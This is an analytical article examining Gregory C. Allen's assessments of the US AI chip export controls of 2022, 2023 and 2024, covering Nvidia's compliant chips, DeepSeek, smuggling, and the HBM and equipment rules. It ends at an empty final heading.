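# Gregory C. Allen on the 2023 and 2024 Updates to US AI Chip Export Controls

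## The October 2022 rule and the chips Nvidia made to comply with it

The United States restricts sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first package of these restrictions on 7 October 2022. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, made slower versions of its best products to comply and went on selling to China for another year. BIS stopped those sales with its October 2023 update. Its December 2024 rules restricted the memory that AI chips need and more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

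Gregory C. Allen has written about the controls from the beginning, and The Wire China, which interviewed him in December 2023, counted him among Washington's most influential analysts of them. He told a Senate subcommittee in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that he had spent three years at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he directed strategy and policy and took part in talks on AI with the Chinese government and the People's Liberation Army. In April 2022 he moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and a year later he became founding director of its Wadhwani Center, which studies AI. By December 2025 he was a senior adviser there. He now runs Decision Tree Research, an independent firm, according to SEMICON Taiwan's speaker page *Mr. Gregory Allen* for a September 2026 event. Much of what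 he reports about the workings of the government and the chip industry comes from unnamed sources, whose accounts outsiders cannot check. Two important claims below (how Nvidia made its first export chip, and when officials understood the problem) rest on these accounts.

### Chips, memory, machines and licences

An AI chip is a processor that performs an enormous number of simple calculations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Developers train a large model on thousands of them at once, so the chips must exchange data with one another quickly (engineers call this interconnect speed) as well as calculate quickly. They must also fetch data quickly from memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes this possible by placing stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, close to the processor. When a model is generating text, memory is often the tighter limit.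 *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, notes that the chip then runs short of memory bandwidth long before it runs short of calculating power.

Chipmaking equipment falls into four main categories. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, deposition tools lay down thin films, etching tools cut material away, and inspection and metrology tools check the result. A factory needs all four, plus spare parts and visits from the equipment makers' engineers to keep them running.

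The October 2022 rule requires exporters to get a licence from BIS before shipping a listed item to China. BIS reviews most applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses them unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. Allen described the rule at the time as a licence requirement de jure and a ban de facto. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) explains that BIS makes an exception for chipmaking items going to plants in China owned by American or allied companies, and reviews those applications case by case.

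Older controls were mostly end-user and end-use controls, which depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer means to do with the product. The best known is the Entity List, on which BIS names organisations that need a licence for specified goods. Allen thinks these controls had a poor record in China. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to military supercomputer centres such as the National University of Defense Technology. The university went on building world-class supercomputers with the banned Xeons, which it got through shell companies. A country-wide control makes every buyer in the country ineligible, so the seller no longer has to guess which customer is a front for the army. However, the seller also loses all its civilian customers there, and smuggling remains possible.

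BIS used both kinds of control in October 2022. The control on AI chips was country-wide. For equipment, a short list of tools needed a licence for any destination in China, while a much wider range of American tools and parts needed one only if they were going to a factory that made advanced chips. "Advanced" meant three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below for logic chips, the processors in phones and computers, and 18 nanometres or less for DRAM. BIS also invoked the foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Chip factories everywhere use American machines, so a Chinese designer could not get round the controls by ordering an equivalent chip from Taiwan.

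In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published the same month, Allen saw four connected aims in the October 2022 rule. The United States would cut China off from the best AI chips, the American software for designing chips, the equipment for making them, and the components China would need to build its own equipment. He described this as "strangling with an intent to kill". He also expected the government to hold the performance limits constant, so that China would fall further behind each year as the rest of the world advanced.

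Allen partly inferred these aims from how the measures fitted together. The official language was milder. BIS wrote of military modernisation, nuclear weapons design and surveillance, and Kendler told exporters that the measures were narrow and would disrupt commerce as little as possible. But she also came close to Allen's description when she repeated the new doctrine of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, that the US should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The earlier policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead.

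### Two thresholds and a fuse

A chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions at once. In the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) set them as follows:

- data transfer to and from other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more, and
- a processing score of 4,800 or more, where the score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

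Multiplying operations per second by the bit length of the numbers puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16) or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8). BIS later named this score total processing performance, or TPP.

Allen explained in October 2022 that the interconnect condition was meant to confine the control to chips built for networking together in data centres, leaving China free to buy powerful chips that work alone, such as those in game consoles. He raised no objection to the condition at the time, though he listed six problems with the policy, including foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies that might smuggle chips home, the lack of allied participation and the limited resources of BIS. His later criticism of the condition therefore has the benefit of hindsight.

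The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could leave the processing power alone and slow down the interconnect. Officials knew this was possible in principle, according to government sources whom Allen cites in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025. They assumed that Nvidia would take the usual several years to develop such a chip, and that Chinese customers would have to make do with the V100, a model from 2017, in the meantime.

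They had missed a routine feature of chip manufacturing. Advanced chips often come out of the factory with small defects, so designers include spare circuits and tiny electrical fuses that the company can blow after manufacture to shut off a faulty part. A flawed chip then loses a little performance but can still be used. Industry sources told Allen that Nvidia blew such fuses on its A100, then its leading product, to bring the interconnect speed below the threshold. Nvidia left the processing power unchanged and sold the result as the A800.

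The public record fits this account well but does not confirm the fuses. Nvidia disclosed in late August 2022 that its top data-centre chips had come under export controls. By 7 November it had confirmed to Reuters that a legal substitute, the A800, was already in production. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) cites a Chinese distributor's specifications, which list the A800's interconnect at 400 gigabytes per second, against 600 for the A100. Ten weeks is too short to design a new AI chip, so Nvidia must have altered one it already had. The fuses would also explain why Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden speed, so a software limit that a customer could lift would not have been enough.

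The H800, the export version of the A100's successor, the H100, followed in March 2023. Nvidia confirmed the chip to Reuters and said that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it (*Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*). Allen reports that the H800 did involve some minor re-engineering. According to Zhao and colleagues, Nvidia cut the speed of data transfer between chips from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. It also weakened 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI.

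An analyst whom Lee quoted called the slower interconnect a clear downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips together, but Allen told The Wire China that it did not seem to hurt Chinese developers very much. In his 2025 report, he cites reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet, that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on sale, because they were close enough to the originals. Yet he also cites DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power for the same result, and he attributes this to using the H800 in place of the H100. These two points are hard to reconcile, because a penalty that large would have made a smuggled H100 worth considerably more to buyers. The absence of a big black market seems the better evidence, since it reflects how buyers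 spent their own money.

### The year of delay

Former officials told Allen that the government understood by December 2022 that sales of the A800 and H800 would defeat the rule's purpose. BIS changed the thresholds in October 2023, ten months later and a year after the original rule. Allen treats the delay as a failure separate from the drafting error.

Nobody outside Nvidia knows how many A800s and H800s went to China in that time. As a proxy, Allen uses the company's disclosed sales to China between 31 October 2022 and 31 October 2023, which came to more than $9 billion. He notes that this includes products with little use in AI. The figure is also based on billing location, which may not be where the chips ended up. It shows that the trade was large, but it is not an estimate of sales of the two chips.

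Allen told The Wire China that Tencent expected its stockpile of the two chips to last several years, so the effects of the first rule could continue long after BIS had corrected it.

### DeepSeek's training run

The most famous product of those chips came out in December 2024, fourteen months after BIS had closed the gap. This was DeepSeek-V3, a model that its makers judged comparable to leading American systems such as GPT-4o. DeepSeek belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had already bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any control applied to them. For V3 it used a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the computing time and prices it at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour:

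| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The numbers are consistent. The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) at 180,000 chip-hours per trillion, for a total of 2.664 million chip-hours. With 2,048 chips, that takes about 1,300 hours, or 54 days.

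The $5.6 million is what it would cost to rent the chips for the final training run. DeepSeek's engineers state that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of serving the model to users. Allen writes that it excludes post-training too, the stage in which developers tune a model's behaviour, but this is a mistake, because the table includes a very small amount for it. The table has no entry for the separate R1-series reasoning model whose abilities the engineers transferred to V3 at that stage. To give a sense of the total cost, Allen cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous sources, that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on AI servers, nearly 300 times the $5.6 million figure.

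The engineering of DeepSeek's V3 model is more informative than its price. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many specialised parts, only a few of which work on any given token. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. This saves a great deal of calculation, but the parts sit on different chips, and a slow interconnect delays the tokens that have to travel between them. DeepSeek's engineers avoided most of the waiting by having each chip calculate on one batch of data while it sends and receives another. They also avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits individual calculations across chips and needs very fast links. Allen follows the industry analyst Ben Thompson in taking these choices as strong evidence that DeepSeek trained on H800s, since its engineers would have had much less reason to make them with H100s. The choices also suggest that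 a good team could work around much of the one handicap that the October 2022 rule had imposed. Allen therefore sees DeepSeek's success as in large part a delayed result of that rule's flaws, while others took it as proof that export controls do not work at all.

### Allen's test for an export control

In the interview with The Wire China, two months after the October 2023 update, Allen explained how he judges all of these rules. One coherent policy is to sell China nearly everything, so that American companies earn as much as possible and can invest the profits in staying ahead. Another is to sell China almost nothing, so that it lacks the tools to replace American suppliers. He thinks it makes no sense to keep announcing that China must not advance while still selling it the means to do so, because China then has every reason to remove American technology from its supply chains and can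 use American technology to do it. He called this "the worst of all possible worlds" and thought that the October 2022 rule had in effect produced it, as had much of what the first Trump administration did.

Allen had used similar reasoning to defend the rule a year earlier. When news of the chip restrictions broke in September 2022, critics objected that the restrictions would only shift Nvidia's Chinese revenue to Chinese competitors. Allen agreed that a ban on chips alone would do that, but argued that the rule made sense because it also denied those competitors the software and machines they needed to catch up.

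The test counts China's motivation to replace American technology against a leaky control, but some of that motivation existed before the October 2022 rule. In 2019, when no significant American control applied to the memory maker YMTC, about 800 people from the company and its suppliers were working full time to remove American technology from its supply chain. Allen traces the alarm back to April 2018, when Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE. If China had decided by then to replace American technology, the October 2022 rule can have added only a limited amount to its determination, and the stronger complaint against the rule is that it denied China too little.

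The test, which ranks half-measures below both extremes, is also harsher than Allen's own verdict on the controls. In his 2025 testimony he called the execution of the strategy "flawed" but still credited it with contributing significantly to the American lead in AI. He also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that without the chip controls the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been built in China. His account suggests that a control with gaps can still be worth having if enough of it works.

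## October 2023: new thresholds, the H20 and the growth of smuggling

By the autumn of 2023 the equipment controls in the October 2022 rule were also falling short. On 29 August, while the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had made the phone's main processor at 7 nanometres, well beyond the 16/14-nanometre level to which BIS had hoped to limit Chinese factories.

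Allen's CSIS paper *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published in October shortly before the update, explained what had gone wrong with the October 2022 rule. The rule made it illegal for American companies to knowingly provide SMIC's advanced lines with spare parts, software updates or maintenance, and officials expected SMIC to shut the lines down or return them to making older kinds of chip. Instead, SMIC's best process had improved.

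SMIC already owned nearly all the equipment it needed before the rule came out. It was selling simple 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, and had been working since early 2020 on the better process it used for Huawei. Industry sources told Allen that chipmakers can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment when moving between these generations. SMIC had also stockpiled machines, and possibly parts. Foreign suppliers remained largely free to sell to it until Japan's controls began in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September. Allen cites a Financial Times analysis which found that China's imports of chipmaking equipment, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023. South Korean companies sold parts and maintenance. Allen's sources disagreed about illegal supplies. One called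 the diversion of American parts and materials "rampant", while others said that rumours of whole machines being diverted were entirely false.

Allen doubted that even a complete American ban on sales to SMIC would close its two advanced plants in Shanghai. He saw a clear path to closing them only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together banned sales to all of China without notice, especially sales of raw materials. The government, however, had not given up on restricting spare parts. Allen told The Wire China that late in 2023 Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, was still expressing confidence in that approach.

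The Mate 60 Pro shows that one country could not stop a well-stocked company within a year by withholding parts, but it is weaker evidence about what several countries could do over a longer period. The Chinese memory maker YMTC fared worse. It had to abandon plans for its most advanced product after the October 2022 rule, though Allen thought this might be temporary.

### The new thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the October 2023 update on 17 October, and most of it took effect a month later. The chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), acknowledged that some chips below the old limits were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones. It dropped the interconnect condition, which had let Nvidia keep selling slowed-down chips. Allen's report on the Huawei phone had cited a reported penalty of only 10 to 30 percent for training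 large models on those chips, far less than the two to four times that DeepSeek's chief executive described.

The new rule keeps the processing score, TPP, and adds performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The area covers only logic circuits made with modern three-dimensional transistors, so stacks of memory beside the processor do not count. For data-centre chips going to China, the thresholds are as follows:

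| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, which BIS will normally refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, which BIS will normally refuse |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more, but below 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| Any other combination | | Nothing under this rule |

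BIS added the density limit to stop Chinese buyers from assembling the power of a restricted chip out of many smaller ones. If a designer cut an H100 into four, each quarter would have a TPP of about 4,000, which is under the main limit. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be more than three times the limit of 5.92. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that BIS did not simply lower the TPP limit to 1,600 because that would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips that officials did not want to control. Density separates efficient new designs from old ones that need more silicon for the same work.

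Allen calls the tier that requires advance notice the "grey zone". The exporter tells BIS about the sale, and BIS and other agencies have 25 days to decide whether it can go ahead without an ordinary licence. The most powerful gaming chips, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, go through the same procedure. CSET noted that nobody outside the government knew what standard the reviewers would apply.

### The H20 and the grey zone

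Nvidia's published specifications are enough to place its chips on this scale. The A800 and H800 kept the processing power of the A100 and H100, so the calculation can use the figures for the originals. TPP here is the peak number of 8-bit operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by eight:

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Performance density | Needed for China |
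|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Licence |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Licence |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Nothing |

Both of the older export chips exceed 4,800, although the A800 does by only 4 percent. BIS could therefore have stopped them by only deleting the interconnect condition. It added the density thresholds to stop the next workaround.

Nvidia's next workaround was the H20. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, but with most of the computing capacity disabled, so it has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP. The idle circuits still count towards the chip's area, which keeps its density low. One grey-zone test begins at a TPP of 2,400 and the other at a density of 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence or advance notice.

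Allen told The Wire China in December 2023 that the H20 offered the best performance allowed in the grey zone and that the government could still block it there. He suggested that BIS might allow a university a few hundred but refuse Baidu tens of thousands. In fact, the H20's specifications put it outside the grey zone. Others at CSIS also misplaced the zone's boundary. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), by William Reinsch and two colleagues, described the zone as covering chips outside both tiers, whose makers would still have to notify the government, but the legal text has no such category.

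The mistake matters because Allen relied on the grey zone when he said that BIS had done "a lot to plug the hole" in the chip controls. He was right about the A800 and H800. But Nvidia had again designed a chip, the H20, to fit just under a published limit. BIS had no routine chance to review H20 orders, so it could not ration the chip by customer and quantity as Allen imagined. To stop H20 sales, BIS would have to change the thresholds or tell Nvidia directly that the chip now needed a licence, as it did in April 2025.

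Allen also argued that even if officials let every H20 through, China would be getting a worse chip than before, which was a real disadvantage. He was clearly right about training large models, since the H20 has less than a sixth of the H800's processing power. The two chips are closer for running a finished model, where memory is often the bottleneck. BIS had not restricted memory in the update, and Nvidia gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H800 (4 terabytes per second against 3.35). Nvidia also restored the chip-to-chip links to the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, because BIS no longer limited their speed.

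Lower thresholds also carried a risk that Allen had described in October. The more the government weakens the Nvidia chips that China can buy, the sooner Chinese companies will find it worth switching to Huawei's. He expected Nvidia to stay ahead for at least a few years, partly because so many programmers depend on its CUDA software. One estimate he cites gave Nvidia 95 percent of AI chip sales in China in 2022. How long Nvidia stayed ahead would depend on how many good chips SMIC could make for Huawei, so the success of the chip rule was tied to that of the equipment rule.

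### Chinese companies abroad

The October 2022 rule had restricted chips by destination, which left Chinese companies free to buy them for data centres in other countries. BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. It also began to require a licence for sales anywhere in the world if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to CSET, BIS had never before used the location of a buyer's headquarters in this way to prevent circumvention.

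In CSET's example, BIS would probably refuse a licence to export H100s to Saudi Arabia if the buyer were a subsidiary of Alibaba, but grant one if it were a subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. The headquarters test applies only to top-tier chips, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam or Britain could still buy grey-zone chips without notifying anyone.

Under the update, Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips over the internet in data centres owned by American or other foreign providers. BIS knew about this and asked the public for advice on what to do. Any estimate of the computing power available to Chinese developers therefore has to include chips rented legally outside China as well as those smuggled into the country.

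The new rules also covered Chinese chip designers who send their plans to foreign factories. These factories cannot easily calculate TPP from a design file and mostly rely on what the customer tells them. BIS now expected them to investigate any design that had more than 50 billion transistors and used high-bandwidth memory. BIS also added 13 Chinese entities to the Entity List, including the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads.

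### The Dutch lithography machines

SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that other leading chipmakers use. To make 7-nanometre chips, it uses older immersion deep ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several exposures. Each exposure has to line up with the others, so a machine's alignment error, or "overlay", must be small. The Bureau of Industry and Security's equipment rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less, and a less accurate group with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometres.

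The machines came from ASML, a Dutch company. American export controls usually apply to a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, in most cases 25 percent. BIS reduced that share to zero for the less accurate group when the machines were going to be used for advanced chips, so a single American component brought a machine under the controls. BIS would not apply this rule if the exporting country put the same machines on its own control list. Emily Benson, a trade specialist, pointed out in CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* that the American thresholds now went further than the Dutch ones, and that this could mean another round of diplomacy.

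Allen called the change "a big deal". He told The Wire China that it effectively blocked Dutch sales of immersion machines. He said SMIC's existing plant would keep running, but the company would find it harder to increase its 7-nanometre capacity twofold, threefold or tenfold.

His summary was broader than the rule. The zero-content provision applies only to machines used to make advanced chips, so it does not stop ASML from supplying factories that make older chips. It is an end-use control, and Allen had reported two months earlier that such controls were failing in China because sellers could not be sure how a buyer would use a machine.

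SMIC also appears to have had room to grow without any new Dutch machines, judging by the figures in his October report. One source put its capacity for advanced chips at 35,000 wafers a month, about a third of it for 7-nanometre chips. An independent analyst, T.P. Huang, estimated that by the end of 2023 SMIC would legally own enough lithography machines to eventually support more than 50,000 wafers a month. SMIC could have increased its 7-nanometre output about fourfold by moving all of that capacity to it. It was unlikely to drop its 14-nanometre customers all at once, but the rule would constrain SMIC only after it had used this spare capacity.

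Low yield was a more immediate limit. Industry sources told Allen that about half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips worked, compared with 76 percent for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC early in its 7-nanometre production. Allen still thought SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year. That estimate assumes no competing demand from Huawei's phones and 35,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, three times what his source said SMIC was producing.

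### A market for smugglers

By banning the H800, BIS removed the legal substitute that had kept demand for smuggled chips low. Allen writes that large smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. In his March 2025 report for CSIS, he cites The Information's reporting on eight smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million.

Eight such networks would have handled at least $800 million. At $20,000 to $40,000 a chip, that would buy between 20,000 and 40,000 chips, enough for ten to twenty clusters the size of the one DeepSeek used to train V3. But $800 million is less than a tenth of the $9 billion that Nvidia earned in China during the last year of legal A800 and H800 sales. The total is a minimum, because it leaves out any network that reporters did not find, but it is not evidence that smuggling had replaced the trade that BIS stopped.

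Reinsch and his colleagues reported in the week of the update that smuggling had already begun. They wrote that smaller Chinese businesses were smuggling in restricted chips, and cited research by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, which found that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory was also doing so. They added that 40,000 to 50,000 "of these chips" were already in China. That number is poor evidence of smuggling, because legal purchases could account for all of it. According to Allen, High-Flyer and four other Chinese companies each had stocks of 10,000 or more chips before the controls. The rest of their account is compatible with Allen's, which concerns large-scale demand. A blacklisted laboratory could not legally buy even an H800, so it had a motive to smuggle when Alibaba and Tencent did not.

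The most specific allegation about a single buyer came from SemiAnalysis, which wrote, again citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 10,000 H100s, along with 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Allen observes that DeepSeek would have had every reason to hide any H100s it used, because it was never legal to sell them to a customer in China. He nevertheless thinks DeepSeek's published account of training V3 on H800s is credible. The H100s would prove smuggling only if they were in China, because until November 2023 a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary could generally buy them for use elsewhere.

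Nvidia's sales to Singapore, which Allen brought into the discussion in December 2024, are a poor measure of smuggling. In March 2025 he said that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address, but only about 2 percent by shipment. Many customers pay through an office in Singapore and have their chips delivered elsewhere, so the 18 percent figure does not mean that almost a fifth of Nvidia's products were smuggled through Singapore. Some of those customers' chips could still have been smuggled, however, since a smuggler can divert chips after they are delivered to another country. Finding out how many reached China would require tracing the chips.

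Allen argues that sellers have little reason to check their customers carefully. A company receives the full price of a chip whether it stays with the declared customer or ends up in China, while careful checks cost money and may lose a sale. He therefore sees fines as the only real deterrent. As of March 2025, the largest administrative penalty BIS had ever imposed was $300 million, which is about what Nvidia's sales to China brought in every twelve days in the year before the update.

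The argument is persuasive about ordinary commercial incentives, but it leaves out criminal prosecution and a seller's interest in avoiding stricter rules. That interest is considerable for Nvidia, because visible smuggling strengthens the case for restricting its legal sales. Larger fines would help only if BIS could enforce them. CSET explains that a company is liable for a diverted chip if it knew that a violation had occurred or was likely. BIS treats deliberate ignorance as a violation in itself, but investigators still have to prove it. Allen notes in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* that BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports, so it depends heavily on companies to police themselves.

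## December 2024: controls on memory and chipmaking equipment

For two years BIS restricted the processors in AI chips but put no country-wide control on their memory. Huawei could therefore design its own AI chips, the Ascend series, and buy the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for them from South Korea. On 2 December 2024, BIS moved to cut off that supply with two sets of rules totalling more than 200 pages. The rules also restricted more chipmaking equipment, including machines made outside the United States, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

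Allen assessed the rules at length for CSIS that month. On the day they came out, he also discussed them with Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, on the ChinaTalk podcast. The podcast's host, Jordan Schneider, gave the rules a C+ at best in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*.

An HBM stack consists of several layers of DRAM joined by vertical connections called through-silicon vias. A small logic chip at the bottom passes data to and from the processor. Memory makers sell the stacks as separate parts, which a packaging plant then mounts beside the processor, so a government can restrict sales of the memory separately from sales of the processor. Patel estimates that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States together make 97 percent of HBM, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth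 Memory* (2026).

Huawei bought HBM mostly from Samsung, which needed the business. Patel said Samsung's HBM was not good enough for Nvidia's best products. China provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024, according to Reuters sources cited in TechNode's *Huawei and Baidu stockpile Samsung HBM chips as US export restrictions loom* (2024).

### The memory threshold and the H20

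BIS measures HBM by memory bandwidth density, which is a stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. A limit on bandwidth alone would have let designers use a larger number of smaller, slower stacks.

Allen gives 3.3 as the density at which the country-wide control begins. In the legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the control applies to any density above 2, and BIS notes that every HBM stack then in production exceeded that. The 3.3 figure is the limit for a separate licence exception, which lets a company sell HBM below that density to China without a licence if it meets certain conditions.

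Memory makers do not usually publish the area of a stack. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*, the analysis on which Allen relied, assumes 100 to 125 square millimetres. With that range, and the HBM2 bandwidths in the encyclopedia article *High Bandwidth Memory*, the densities are as follows:

| Generation | Gigabytes per second per stack | Density at 125 mm² | Density at 100 mm² | Could the exception apply? |
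|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, original | 256 | 2.0 | 2.6 | Yes |
| HBM2, after a 2018 update | 307 | 2.5 | 3.1 | Yes |
| HBM2E | 461 | 3.7 | 4.6 | No |

The ceiling therefore falls between HBM2, which the Chinese memory maker CXMT was beginning to produce, and HBM2E, which most Chinese buyers wanted from Samsung, according to Asia Times' *China racing to stockpile AI-powering HBM chips*.

Allen's error makes little difference to which generations China can buy, but it understates the restrictions on HBM2. A seller of HBM2 must deal directly with the company that designed the finished chip and ship the memory straight to the packaging plant. The finished chip must stay below the performance limits for AI chips. If the plant belongs to a Chinese company, it must send the packaged chips back to the memory seller, who counts the stacks and must investigate if more than 1 percent are missing.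 Allen correctly reports that these conditions keep HBM2 out of Huawei's Ascend chips, but later in the same assessment he lists "legally acquired HBM2" as one of Huawei's remaining options, which makes sense only if he means memory made in China.

Nvidia could still sell the H20 to Chinese companies, although the chip contains HBM3, which now required a licence to be sold to them separately. This was because BIS excluded packages that combine memory and logic from the memory control if their main function is processing. The H20 was subject only to the limits on processing score and performance density, which BIS had not changed since October 2023. Allen correctly concluded that H20 sales could continue, but he quoted the wrong passage, a note about memory "permanently affixed" to a logic chip. That note concerns the small interface chip at the bottom of a memory stack, and it brings such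 stacks under the control.

A Chinese AI company could thus buy HBM3 attached to an Nvidia processor, while Huawei could not buy even HBM2E for its own processors. Allen expected this to give Nvidia a considerable advantage over its Chinese competitors. He thought a Chinese anti-monopoly investigation of Nvidia, announced a week after the rules, would matter more to the company. He called the investigation thinly veiled retaliation.

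AI Frontiers reports that several Taiwanese firms took advantage of the exclusion in late 2024 and early 2025 by loosely attaching Samsung HBM to very simple processors, so that buyers in China could remove it. SemiAnalysis concluded that this trade had stopped based on the firms' revenues returning to normal, which is suggestive but indirect evidence.

### Machines that contain a chip

A ban on HBM sales would achieve little if China could buy the machines to make HBM itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announces controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software. The country-wide list now covers machines that etch holes for through-silicon vias when the holes are at least ten times as deep as they are wide. BIS believes this ratio separates advanced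 packaging from older processes.

BIS also rewrote its definition of advanced DRAM. The old test was circuit spacing of 18 nanometres or less, and Patel said that CXMT had got round it by relabelling a 17-nanometre process as 18.5. The new test uses the area of each memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre. Stacking layers puts more memory in each square millimetre, so a factory that makes HBM is likely to count as advanced.

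In other respects, BIS loosened the equipment controls. It moved seven types of tools from the country-wide list to a list that mainly affects named companies, because chipmakers also use these tools to make older chips. The seven types include the less accurate immersion lithography machines that BIS had added in October 2023.

The biggest legal change was to the foreign direct product rule. BIS now claims authority over a listed machine built anywhere in the world if it contains even one chip made with American equipment. Almost every chip factory uses such equipment, so BIS expects exporters to presume that any listed machine containing a chip is covered. The new rule applies to all buyers in China for the most advanced tools, and to sixteen organisations for a much longer list of tools. Those organisations include SMIC subsidiaries and factories connected to Huawei, according to Rhodium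 Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*.

Allen noted that the rule could in theory cover a Chinese machine built entirely from Chinese chips, although nobody expected its maker to comply. In practice, the rule targeted American and allied companies. Patel said that since the first controls, Lam Research had greatly expanded production in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA had done the same in Singapore. Allen thought the new rule ended any argument that machines built there were outside American jurisdiction.

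BIS exempted machines exported from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, therefore needs an American licence to ship an advanced tool to China from Malaysia but not from Japan. BIS exempted the 33 countries by name, so a country on the list can keep its exemption even if its own controls are weaker than the American ones. Other countries can qualify by adopting equivalent controls, although Allen mostly presents the whole exemption as a reward for doing so.

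A seller's liability depends on what it knew or should have known. To make it harder for sellers to claim ignorance, BIS added eight "red flags", or warning signs, that a seller must resolve before shipping. One is an order for advanced equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only older chips. Another is a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List. Allen welcomed the additions but found it disheartening that they had taken two years.

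He drew a similar lesson from the 140 Entity List additions, most of them Chinese equipment makers and their subsidiaries. He asked why it was necessary to name these companies if the end-use controls had been working, and he took the listings as an admission that sellers had not policed themselves well. He also thought the listings would give Japanese and Dutch officials, who have fewer staff to investigate customers, a clear list to follow. They would also help restrict the sale of components to Chinese toolmakers, a trade the allies had not yet controlled.

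### Nine months of warning

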